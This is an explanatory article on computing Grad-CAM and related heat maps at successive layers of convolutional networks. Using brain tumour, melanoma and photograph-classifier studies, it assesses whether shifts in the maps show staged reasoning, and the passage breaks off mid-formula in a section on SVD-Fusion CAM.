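# Layer-by-layer heat maps in convolutional networks: computing them, measuring shifts in focus, and judging claims of staged reasoning

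## What it means to say where a network looks at each layer

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image through a series of layers and returns an answer, such as the name of an object or the outline of a tumour. A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks some parts of the image as more important than others, and software can compute one at any layer. Heat maps are a popular way to explain what these networks do, particularly in medical imaging, where doctors want reasons to trust an output.

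Some researchers compute heat maps at several layers of one network, compare them from early to late, and read the changes as a record of how the network reached its answer. For example, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019) wrote in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* that their networks "first pay attention to the entire brain, then the general tumor region" and arrive at the finer outline only at the end. Whether heat maps can support such a claim depends on what each map measures, which depends on how the layers work.

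### Convolution, feature maps and resolution

A digital image is a grid of numbers, or a stack of grids, with one per colour in a photograph or one per scan type in an MRI study. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, which are blocks of weights learned in training. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and a 5 by 5 by 3 filter. Each placement adds up 75 products plus a constant. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so the result is a 28 by 28 grid.

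That grid is called a feature map, and each of its cells holds one number. Six filters produce six feature maps, also called channels, and each filter in the next layer extends through all six. Most networks apply a function called ReLU to these maps, which turns negative numbers into zero. A high number in a cell means the filter's pattern is present at that place. In the first layer the patterns tend to be edges and colour contrasts, while deeper filters tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters.

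Networks also shrink their grids with depth. Max pooling divides a feature map into small blocks, typically 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest number in each. A convolution can also shrink the grid through its stride, the number of cells the filter moves between placements. A stride of 2 halves the grid in each direction. Each halving doubles the distance between neighbouring cells, measured in pixels of the original image. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 56 by 56 map has cells 4 pixels apart and a 7 by 7 map has cells 32 pixels apart.

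While the grid gets coarser, each cell draws on more of the image. The receptive field of a cell is the patch of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a network whose layers form a single chain:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Each layer widens the field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the spacing of the cells it works on. VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has thirteen convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, arranged in five blocks that are each followed by 2 by 2 pooling. Applying the formula block by block to a 224-pixel image gives the following figures. The last row matches the 212 pixels that Araujo and colleagues list for the whole network.

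| Point in VGG-16 | Size of feature map | Spacing of cells (pixels) | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolution of block 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 |
| Last convolution of block 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 |
| Last convolution of block 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 |
| Last convolution of block 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 |
| Last convolution of block 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 |
| Final pooling | 7 × 7 | 32 | 212 |

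A single hot cell in a late 7 by 7 heat map appears on the image as a blob about 32 pixels wide, although pixels from a patch 212 wide may have produced it. In ResNet-50, another standard classifier, the receptive field at the last layer is 483 pixels wide, so even a corner cell of the map covers the entire image. Heat over a tumour therefore shows that a cell centred there contributed to the network's output, but not that tumour pixels alone are responsible.

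The position of a cell is still informative, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field have far more influence than those at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that under simplifying assumptions the influence falls off like a bell curve. In a stack of $n$ similar layers, the full receptive field grows in proportion to $n$, but the width of the curve grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. In a network they measured for labelling street scenes, the last convolutional layer had a full receptive field of 505 pixels, but the region with noticeable influence was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after.

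### Three questions for one picture

People tend to use one heat map to answer three different questions: what a layer responds to, how those responses affect the network's output, and which pixels of the image matter to that output. The answers can easily differ. A layer may respond strongly to the edge of the skull in a brain scan even though the skull doesn't affect the output, because later layers give that response no weight.

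Software for explaining networks separates some of these questions. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation for a PyTorch library, distinguishes primary attribution, which scores input features by their contribution to the output, from layer attribution, which scores the units of a hidden layer, and neuron attribution, which traces a single hidden unit back to the input. These distinctions are less clear in practice. A PyTorch tutorial describes layer attribution as examining the "activity" of a hidden layer, which is closer to asking what the layer responds to.

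*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) splits the network in two at the layer of interest. The first part turns the image into that layer's responses, and the second part turns those responses into a score for a given answer. An activation map uses only the first part. It shows how strongly the cells respond, for instance by adding up all channels at each position, and is the same whichever answer one wants to explain. An attribution map also takes account of how the second part uses the responses. These terms are not used consistently. Many papers call a single feature map an "activation map", and the technique named class activation mapping produces attribution maps.

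Neither type establishes which pixels matter. A researcher can test that directly by covering patches of the image and recording how much the score changes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared the heat maps from their own attribution method with the results of this test on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254. The older methods they tried reached 0.168 to 0.220. The correlation for Grad-CAM is still weak, and they measured it at the last convolutional layer, where the method works best.

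### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the simplest attribution map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised it for networks in which very little happens after the last convolutional layer: the network pools each feature map into one number, multiplies that number by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score for each class. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the response of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The map $M^c$ and the score $S^c$ are then

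$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad S^c = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}.$$

CAM is attractive because, by the second equation, the cells of the map add up exactly to the score, apart from a bias term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero.

Suppose the last layer has two channels and a grid of two cells, left and right. The first channel responds with 4 on the left and 0 on the right, the second with 0 on the left and 2 on the right. If the weights for "tumour" are 1 and 0.5, the map shows 4 on the left and 1 on the right. If the weights for "healthy" are 0.25 and 2, it shows 1 on the left and 4 on the right. The heat moves from left to right although the layer's responses are the same, whereas an activation map that adds up the channels would show 4 and 2 in both cases. Zhou and colleagues saw this in real photographs, such as one of a domed building where the map for "dome" lit the round upper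 part and the map for "palace" lit the flat part below.

Many networks have a more complicated second part, so there is no single weight to read off. Grad-CAM estimates one from gradients. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score $y^c$ would change if one cell rose by a tiny amount, and the software obtains it for all cells together by working backwards from the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of a channel over its $Z$ cells and uses the average as that channel's weight:

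$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The ReLU at the end keeps only the cells that count in favour of class $c$. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

In a network built for CAM, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging it loses no information and Grad-CAM matches CAM up to a constant factor. In other networks, the weight is what Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of the later layers, treating them as though they multiplied each channel by a fixed number. That number applies at every position, even if the later layers use the channel over the tumour and ignore it over the skull. Gradient times activation, a related method,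 avoids the averaging by multiplying the activation and gradient cell by cell.

### Computing a map at an earlier layer

The Grad-CAM formula can also be applied to layers before the last. To get a map at layer $l$, the software runs the image through the whole network, stores the responses of layer $l$, passes the gradient of the score back to that layer, and combines the two as before. It then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring cells, and usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Interpolation makes the map look smooth but adds no detail.

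A network that outlines tumours scores every pixel, so it has no single class score. Natekar and colleagues therefore averaged the scores for one tumour class over the output and took the gradient of that average. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) applies the same idea to three-dimensional brain scans but sums the scores instead of averaging them. It then enlarges the maps to blocks of 128 by 128 by 128 and reassembles the blocks to cover the full head. For networks that predict physical fields, *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) sums all the predicted values, so its maps do not concern any particular answer.

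A Grad-CAM map at layer $l$ thus combines responses from the layers up to $l$ with weights that come from everything after it. Natekar and colleagues describe their maps as showing "what each layer of the network looks at", which leaves out the weights. Even the third layer's map can't be computed until the last layer has run. If that map highlights the tumour, this doesn't show that the network had found the tumour by the third layer. The map would look much the same if the third layer responded to all sorts of bright tissue and later layers relied mainly on the channels that happen to be strong in the tumour.

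Early maps are also the least dependable. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localization got progressively worse at shallower layers, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes shallow maps as often noisy and less specific to the class. Captum's notes on Grad-CAM recommend the last convolutional layer. Comparing maps from the first layer to the last therefore uses the method well outside the setting its inventors recommended. In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues saw only small changes between most adjacent layers and larger ones where the network reduces the dimensions of its feature maps, which suggests that some of the movement is related to the coarser grid.

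### The staged reading

Here, a layer's focus means where the heat lies on a map computed at that layer. The staged reading is the claim that changes in focus from layer to layer show successive steps of a decision. It combines a descriptive claim with a causal one, and the first can be true even if the second is false. The descriptive claim is that the heat moves in a regular order, say from whole brain to tumour to tumour core. A researcher can check this by measuring the share of heat in each region. The causal claim is that each layer's focus reflects an intermediate result that later layers build on. If so, disturbing an early result should spoil the later ones in a predictable way.

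Natekar and colleagues made both when they called their findings "human-understandable traces of inference", and later papers make similar claims. *Self-explainable Operator Learning* attributes the change in its maps across four stages to "hierarchical feature abstraction". *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) presents a network designed so that its feature maps change gradually into the final Grad-CAM map, and proves that rescaled values shift by at most $1/N$ per layer in a network of $N$ layers. According to the paper, this helps a user see which classes the model is considering at a given depth. But the proof only limits how fast the values change, and the claim that an intermediate map shows the model considering a class would need separate evidence.

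Calling a heat map "attention" makes the causal claim sound more secure than it is. A trained attention module is part of the network. It computes weights while processing the image and uses them to strengthen or weaken features, so it directly affects the answer. A researcher computes a post-hoc map such as Grad-CAM from the finished network, and doing so does not change the answer. Some papers still call post-hoc maps attention maps; for example, *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) deliberately uses the term for the output of Grad-CAM and a related method.

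Depth does give the computation an order, because each layer's output depends only on earlier layers. In a simple chain, layer 10 can't be computed until layer 9 is finished. Within a layer, however, the same filters run over every position, and no position's result depends on another's. Layer 10 applies the same arithmetic to the background, the skull and the tumour, so a region that is cold on its heat map has had as much processing as a hot one. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry an early layer's output directly to a much later one, so their layers don't form a single chain.

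A system that looks at one thing after another needs extra components. *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection* (2016) describes one that classifies an image, uses CAM to pick out an informative region, classifies again based on that region, and repeats the process with a separately trained classifier for each round. The region chosen in one round determines what the next classifier receives. An ordinary convolutional network makes no such choice between layers.

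## Brain tumour networks that seemed to narrow their focus step by step

The brain tumour study by Natekar and colleagues is the clearest example of the staged reading. They trained three networks to outline gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, using BraTS 2018, a public collection of MRI scans on which experts have marked the parts of each tumour. They then computed Grad-CAM maps at the internal layers and compared them from the first layer to the last.

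All three networks work on two-dimensional slices of a scan. Each has an encoder, which shrinks the grids as a classifier does, and a decoder, which enlarges them until there is a score for every pixel. The DenseUnet and the ResUnet are U-Nets, which have skip connections running directly from the encoder to the decoder. Their encoders come from the image classifiers DenseNet-121 and ResNet. The SimUnet has much the same design as the ResUnet but no skip connections. It also lacks residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output.

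Natekar and colleagues tested the networks on 48 scans held out from training. The table gives each network's Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the experts' outline, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. A perfect match scores 1. The whole tumour includes the surrounding swelling, the core excludes it, and the enhancing tumour is the part of the core that brightens after an injection of contrast agent.

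| Region | DenseUnet | ResUnet | SimUnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.830 | 0.788 | 0.743 |
| Tumour core | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.693 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.523 |

These scores weren't meant to set records. The aim was to compare common designs, and two-dimensional networks made the comparison easier to picture.

### From an outline to a single score

Because Grad-CAM explains one number, Natekar and colleagues averaged the scores for each class over the whole output. If $\Phi^c_p$ is the score for class $c$ at output pixel $p$, and there are $P$ pixels, the number to explain is

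$$y^c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \Phi^c_p .$$

From there they applied ordinary Grad-CAM at each layer.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each map mixes the explanations for all the output pixels, including those far from the tumour. It shows roughly which places hold features that raise the class score somewhere in the image. It can't show why the network drew the edge of a tumour in one place rather than a few pixels further out.

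### What the maps looked like

In the first layers of all three networks, the heat maps highlighted the background. In the DenseUnet and ResUnet, the heat moved to the brain and the whole tumour within a few layers, and the finer outline appeared only near the end. The necrotic (dead) and enhancing parts of the tumour often separated last. In the SimUnet, the tumour did not stand out until the final few layers.

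Natekar and colleagues suggested that skip and residual connections help the early layers learn where the tumour is. This is possible, because gradients travel back through these connections during training and shape the early filters. But there is another possible explanation for the early tumour heat. A skip connection feeds an early encoder layer's output directly to some of the last decoder layers, so the Grad-CAM weights at the early layer partly reflect how those late layers use that output. If they use its fine detail to trace the tumour, the tumour will show up on the early map, even though the network uses that detail only near the end.

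The SimUnet's Grad-CAM maps raise a more serious problem because they failed to show information about the tumour's position that the middle layers must have carried. Natekar and colleagues wrote that these layers "seem to learn almost no spatial information". But the SimUnet has no skip connections, so its decoder receives only what the middle layers pass on, and it still outlined whole tumours with a Dice score of 0.743. The position may have been encoded as a pattern across many channels. A layer without tumour heat may therefore hold everything the network needs to find the tumour, so it is risky to assume that the network first finds the tumour at the layer where a map first highlights it.

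### The case for a human-like order

Natekar and colleagues compared the order of the maps with human vision. In 1977 the psychologist David Navon showed people large letters made of small ones and found that they tend to perceive the large letter first. Later work has generally supported this effect, called global precedence, though it has exceptions. A network that focuses first on the brain, then on the tumour, and then on the tumour's parts seems to do something similar.

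Several findings support the comparison. The networks were trained only to match the final outlines, so nothing required them to work in this order. The data had no labels for the whole brain or for healthy tissue, yet the heat covered the brain before it settled on the tumour. Networks with different designs showed a similar progression, which was clearest in the one that performed best. Natekar and colleagues call the results "not unexpected" but "not trivial either".

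They also drew evidence from network dissection, which tests whether single filters respond to things people can name. For each filter, they collected its responses over the whole dataset and found the threshold that only the highest 1% exceeded. They then enlarged the filter's feature map for a given scan to the size of the image and marked everything above the threshold. They divided the overlap between the marked area and the experts' outline of a structure by the total area the two covered. If the result was high enough, they counted the filter as a detector.

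Natekar and colleagues found separate filters for the whole tumour, the tumour core and the swelling. One filter in the ResUnet covered the white and grey matter, which the network had never been trained to label. These filters make it easier to believe that heat over the corresponding regions reflects something the network has learned to distinguish. The researchers compared the filters to regions of the human brain that respond specifically to faces.

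But the way they cleaned up the dissection partly shaped its results. They chose the 1% threshold because it gave the best results, both by eye and by overlap with the known outlines. They also kept only the largest connected area inside the brain, which can make a scattered response look compact. For structures without an expert outline, such as white and grey matter, they judged the match by eye.

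Even if every filter does what its label suggests, the dissection is better evidence of a division of labour than of a sequence. The supplement by Natekar and colleagues shows different filters in a single ResUnet layer picking out different parts of the same brain, and the same is true of a layer in the DenseUnet's first encoding block. Filters in the same layer operate in parallel. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes the results as evidence of "modularity in the inference process", which is a fair summary of the filters but doesn't imply that the modules run in sequence.

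### Missing measurements and controls

Natekar and colleagues illustrated the change in focus with example maps from selected layers of the three networks and, in the supplement, from consecutive layers of the ResUnet. They did not measure the share of heat in each region or report how often the order held across the 48 test scans. The evidence linking a clear progression to good performance comes from three networks that also differ in design. They acknowledged that more experiments on a wider range of models were needed to tell whether the behaviour is consistent.

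They also reported no control that could separate a learned strategy from the effects of the architecture. They could have computed the same maps in an untrained network with random weights, or in a network trained on shuffled labels, for instance with each scan paired with a different patient's tumour outline. If the heat still moved from background to brain to the middle of the brain, the movement would be little help in explaining how a trained network finds tumours.

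Cao and Wu ran the first of these controls on photographs in *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021). They added up the channels of a ResNet-50 at each position, treated the positions above the average as the object, and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered. The network found the object in 48.2% of ImageNet photographs with random weights, compared with 51.9% after training. They then repeated the test after removing the later stages of the network.

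| Stages of ResNet-50 kept | Untrained (% correct) | Trained (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| First two | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| First three | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| First four | 47.2 | 49.9 |
| All five | 48.2 | 51.9 |

Both versions dip at the second stage and then improve. From the first stage to the last, the untrained network gains 6.9 percentage points and the trained one 7.8. Random filters produce nearly the same gain as trained ones, so the trained network's improvement alone doesn't show that it learned to close in on the object layer by layer.

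Cao and Wu suspect that this happens because backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects. Smooth areas are more likely to produce values that ReLU sets to zero, and each added layer gives another chance for this. When they replaced ReLU with arctan, which treats positive and negative values alike, the untrained network dropped to 36.6%. Smoother variants of ReLU did as well as ReLU or slightly better.

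This evidence only partly applies to brain tumours. ImageNet photographs often contain one large object, so even a box around the entire image is sometimes correct. Cao and Wu also used activation maps, and when they tried CAM on a network with random weights, its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 33.8%. Grad-CAM may also depend more on training than activation maps do. Still, a brain scan has a plainer background than most photographs, because the area outside the head is black. Of the steps in the narrowing, random filters seem most likely to reproduce the move from background to brain.

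The last step may need no special explanation either. U-Nets usually end with a 1 by 1 convolution, which computes the score at each pixel as a weighted sum of the channels at that pixel plus a constant $b^c$. In that case the Grad-CAM weight of each channel is simply its weight in the sum divided by $P$, and the map at the layer just before the output is

$$L^c_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\Phi^c_{ij} - b^c\big).$$

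Apart from the constant, this is the network's score map with negative values removed (assuming the scores are taken before any final rescaling into probabilities). The final map of any network that outlines tumours well will closely follow the tumour, whatever happened in earlier layers.

The shape of a U-Net matters for the remaining, middle part of the sequence, from brain to tumour. The decoder starts from a coarse grid and gains detail each time it enlarges the grid, so small structures such as the enhancing tumour can only separate clearly towards the end. The network's designers chose this coarse-to-fine order, so it would appear even if the network had no strategy of processing large structures first.

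### From whole to part, or from part to whole

Descriptions of convolutional networks usually give the opposite order, in which early layers detect edges, later ones parts, and the last whole objects. The team behind the tumour study also used this description in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging using Concept Graphs* (Kori, Natekar and colleagues, 2020). They grouped filters with similar weights in a U-Net with residual connections and made a modified Grad-CAM map for each group. They described the groups in layers 3 and 5 mainly as edges, while those in layers 13 to 21 covered boundaries of the brain and tumour and, at the end, the tumour core. They took this as a sign that filters become more complex with depth. The 2024 neuroimaging review calls this progression from edges to tumour "hierarchical", the same word Natekar and colleagues use for going from brain to tumour.

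Both descriptions can be true because one refers to how much of the image the heat covers and the other to how much of the image a single cell can respond to. When an early map shows heat across the entire brain, thousands of cells are each responding to their own small patch. In the first block of VGG-16, each patch is at most 5 pixels wide, so no cell there can respond to the shape of a brain.

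This weakens the comparison with Navon's experiments. People who see the large letter first have recognized its overall shape, which an early convolutional layer cannot do. The comparison works better for the decoder, which receives information from large receptive fields before it restores the detail, but its coarse-to-fine order is part of the design.

Kori and colleagues went further than the original study by looking for links between layers. They kept one group of filters in an earlier layer, set the others to zero, and recorded the responses in a later layer. They then repeated this with only one group kept in the later layer too. They drew a link between the two groups if the two sets of responses shared enough information, and called a chain of links an inference trail. This is closer to a causal test than a row of heat maps. But the links depend on a chosen threshold. They also concern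 the responses of a later layer, so they don't show whether removing an early group would spoil the final outline.

The trails are also less orderly than their summary suggests. Kori and colleagues describe a movement from the outer edges of the brain to white and grey matter, then to the tumour's boundary and finally its interior. Their example for the enhancing tumour goes from edges to white matter to the tumour boundary, back out to the boundary of the brain, and then to the lower boundary of the tumour. In a second network, which grades eye damage from diabetes, the trail for a severe case starts with the optic cup and hard exudates (small fatty deposits) and only then reaches the blood vessels.

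A radiologist who reviewed the tumour trails said their hierarchical approach was in line with how radiologists think. The radiologist also said that a specialist would see a glioma on this kind of scan immediately, and that this perception can't generally be broken down into steps like these. The second comment weakens the idea that the trails match how an expert finds a tumour.

### Later reports of the same pattern

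Recent studies still interpret layer-by-layer maps this way, although their own results often don't fit a steady narrowing. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Approach to Enhance Transparency of Classifier Models*, used knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns partly from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their student had five convolutional layers and sorted brain scans into three tumour types and a tumour-free class with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the teacher. With so few layers, they could inspect a map for each one.

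Jiang and colleagues averaged all the channels in a layer and said the resulting maps showed how the network reaches its decision. For brain tumours, the first layers showed the contours of the brain, the third began to show shapes and textures, and the fourth concentrated on regions related to the predicted class. In the fifth layer, the heat spread out again and covered most of the image. They attributed this to max pooling, which had made the grid so coarse that even a small feature could fill a large area.

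That explanation is sensible, but it should apply to the other layers and datasets too. They also used five-layer students for eye disease and Alzheimer's disease, and described the late maps there as sharper or more selective. For a healthy eye, the heat covered nearly the whole image, which they took as a sign that there was nothing abnormal to find. So they attributed broad heat to pooling in one case and to the content of the image in another. The maps came from a single image per class, and activation maps can't show which regions the network used for the predicted class.

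Moodi, Khodadadi Shoushtari and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Xception UNet (AXUNet)*, used Grad-CAM to compare three layers of a newer brain tumour network on four scans. The network had a whole-tumour Dice score of 0.926 on BraTS 2021. Most of the heat lay near the centre of the tumour, whichever part the network was outlining. At the first attention module, however, some fell on the brain's folds and the surrounding fluid, possibly because these are bright on one type of scan. In one case, the shallower layers showed heat for a small enhancing tumour but the deeper layers did not. Deeper layers in a U-shaped network are usually nearer its coarse middle, so the tumour may have been too small for their grid.

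Unlike the tumour studies, a skin cancer study by Garcia, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Clinical Application of Vision Transformers for Melanoma Classification*, includes a measurement at every layer. They trained a vision transformer to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer divides the image into patches, here 196, and at each layer computes attention weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. These weights are part of the network's computation, whereas a Grad-CAM map is not. Garcia and colleagues displayed the weights for one image across all 24 layers and described a shift from the whole lesion and its surroundings to small irregular areas. They likened the early layers to the way a clinician begins an examination.

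They also calculated the average entropy of the attention weights over a validation set. Entropy is high when attention is spread evenly over the patches and low when a few patches receive most of it. It peaked at 0.8615 in layer 3, fell to about 0.52 by layer 10, stayed near that level for several layers, and reached its lowest value of 0.4354 in layer 19. It then rose to 0.7241 in layer 24, about the same as in layer 7, so attention broadened again just before the answer rather than narrowing steadily from layer to layer.

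The training history makes the comparison with a clinician even harder to defend. The network started with weights learned from ImageNet, and in the best version Garcia and colleagues retrained only the last six layers on skin images. Most of the narrowing took place in layers 1 to 18, which were never trained on skin images, so it was not a strategy for examining skin. Attention spread out again in the six retrained layers.

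### A network designed to narrow its focus

In all these cases, researchers looked for a sequence in a network that nobody had told to follow one. Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention*, built the sequence in. Their system writes a description of a chest X-ray using a version of the language model GPT-2 with 12 layers. A separate network first marks the lungs and heart on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. The system blurs this mask by a different amount for each layer of the language model and adds it to the scores from which that layer computes its attention. The width of the blurring filter at layer $l$ is

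$$k_l = 3 + 2\,(13 - l),$$

which gives 27 cells at the first layer and 5 at the last. The early layers thus receive a diffuse push towards the chest as a whole, and the late ones a sharper push towards the lungs and heart.

In a trial on 8,000 X-ray studies, the mask raised the reports' average F1 score across five important conditions from 0.083 to 0.238. The F1 score penalizes both missed and false findings. A third version, which blocked attention to everything outside the mask, did worse than the one that only nudged attention toward it. The only planned difference between the versions was how they used the mask, so these comparisons show that it changes what the system writes.

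Muñiz-De-León and colleagues credited part of the benefit to the broad-to-narrow order, but they did not test the order separately. They could have blurred every layer's mask equally, or reversed the sequence so that the sharpest mask came first. If either version had worked equally well, the gain would have come from pointing the system at the lungs and heart, not from the order.

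## Heat maps compared at every layer of two image classifiers

The main brain tumour studies used Grad-CAM or a closely related method, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift in their heat maps came from the networks and how much from the method. Computing several kinds of map at the same layers of the same network helps to separate the two. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) did this in *There and Back Again* for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using ordinary photographs. They found that Grad-CAM works well at the last convolutional layer and badly at almost every other layer.

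### Two steps behind several kinds of map

The analysis starts from how a network learns. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so the adjustment training makes to each weight is a sum with one term for each position. The first step, extraction, takes the terms belonging to a position as that position's contribution. The second step, aggregation, combines these terms, which are usually numerous, into one number, the heat at that position.

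To apply this anywhere in a network, Rebuffi and colleagues imagine inserting an extra layer that changes nothing. It might multiply each channel $k$ by a factor $\alpha_k$, with every factor set to 1. As before, $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. Write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to that response. The gradient for the factor is then

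$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}.$$

Each position contributes one product per channel, and adding these products over the channels gives gradient times activation:

$$\sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}.$$

The imaginary layer could instead add a constant of zero to each channel. In that case a position contributes only its gradients, and taking the largest absolute value gives the plain gradient map, $\max_k |g^k_{ij}|$. A third option is a 1 by 1 convolution that passes every channel through unchanged. This has a weight for each pair of input and output channels, so a position contributes a whole table of products. NormGrad, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced, squares all the entries in the table, adds them up and takes the square root. The result simplifies to

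$$\sqrt{\sum_k (g^k_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k (A^k_{ij})^2}.$$

A variant called selective NormGrad sets the negative products of gradient and response to zero and measures the size of what remains.

These methods can assign different heat to the same position. Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 4 there. The table gives the heat for two possible pairs of gradients.

| Method | Gradients 2 and −1 | Gradients 2 and −3 |
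|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | −6 |
| NormGrad | 11.2 | 18.0 |
| Selective NormGrad | 6 | 6 |

In the second case the position counts against the answer on balance, but only gradient times activation reflects this.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so it fits the scheme only where the gradient is the same at every position, as it is just before the final pooling in ResNet-50. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, notes that Grad-CAM and gradient times activation give the same heat map there. The two methods can therefore differ only at earlier layers.

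### The pointing game

Rebuffi and colleagues compared the methods using a test called the pointing game. They used the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection in which people have drawn boxes around objects such as dogs and cars. For each kind of object in a photograph, they computed a map and found its hottest point. A point on the object, or within 15 pixels of it, counted as a hit. They calculated the hit rate for each kind of object, then averaged the rates.

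Always pointing at the middle of the image scores 69.6% on the test, because objects in photographs tend to be large and central. The same strategy scores 42.4% on the test's harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present.

ResNet-50 consists of an initial convolution followed by four blocks of layers. The table gives each method's score at its best depth.

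| Method | Best block | All images (%) | Harder subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 90.2 | 81.9 |
| Selective NormGrad | 4 | 87.4 | 77.0 |
| NormGrad | 3 | 84.6 | 72.2 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 83.9 | 70.3 |
| Middle of the image | – | 69.6 | 42.4 |

Grad-CAM and gradient times activation scored almost the same at the end of this network, as expected. But at most other layers, Grad-CAM scored lower than pointing at the middle of the image. Gradient times activation and both forms of NormGrad did much better at earlier layers.

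The best depth also depends on the method. Someone using only plain gradients could conclude that ResNet-50 locates objects most accurately in its second block, while someone using only Grad-CAM on the same photographs would conclude that it does so at the very end. A method's best depth isn't fixed either, since plain gradients did best at the last layer of VGG-16 on the full set of images.

Rebuffi and colleagues checked whether maps from different layers held complementary information. They added or multiplied the maps and tried four ways of weighting the layers, such as equal weights or weights that grow with depth. The best combination raised the score for gradient times activation from 90.2% to 91.2% on ResNet-50, and from 74.5% to 77.4% on the harder images with VGG-16. These gains are modest and depend on the weights, since one choice lowered the score on the harder images with VGG-16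 by about 7 points. Still, they suggest that the earlier maps held some detail that the last one lacked. Grad-CAM gained only 0.2 points on ResNet-50, and on VGG-16 even its best combination lowered the score from 86.6% to 80.6%.

The pointing game is a limited test of explanations. It checks only one point per map and counts that point as correct if it falls on the object, whether or not the network relied on the object. If a network recognized boats by the water around them, an accurate map would score poorly.

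### Why averaging removes the class at early layers

Selvaraju and colleagues attributed Grad-CAM's decline at shallow layers to small receptive fields, which limit each cell to local features. But gradient times activation uses the same receptive fields and declines less, so this can't be the only reason. Rebuffi and colleagues point to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients.

Suppose a channel in an early layer responds to fur, and a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The channel's activation is 1 at both animals. Later layers combine the fur with nearby shapes, such as ears, so the gradient for "cat" is 1 at the cat and −0.5 at the dog. For "dog" the two values are swapped. Because both activations are 1, gradient times activation gives these same values, and its heat map differs between the two classes. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 for either class, so it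 puts the same heat on both animals whichever class it is explaining.

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it can separate the cat from the dog only if some channels already respond more to one than to the other. Late layers have many such channels. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's responses to see how this changes with depth, and recorded how often it identified the object. Accuracy generally rose with depth in both networks, so earlier responses were less specific to a class.

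Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, put the cost of averaging in mathematical terms. They arrange the gradients of a layer in a table $G$ with one row for each of its $N$ positions and one column for each channel. A map uses some table of weights $W$ in place of $G$. If the responses change slightly by $\Delta A$, the error in predicting the change in the score is at most

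$$\lVert G - W\rVert \, \lVert \Delta A\rVert,$$

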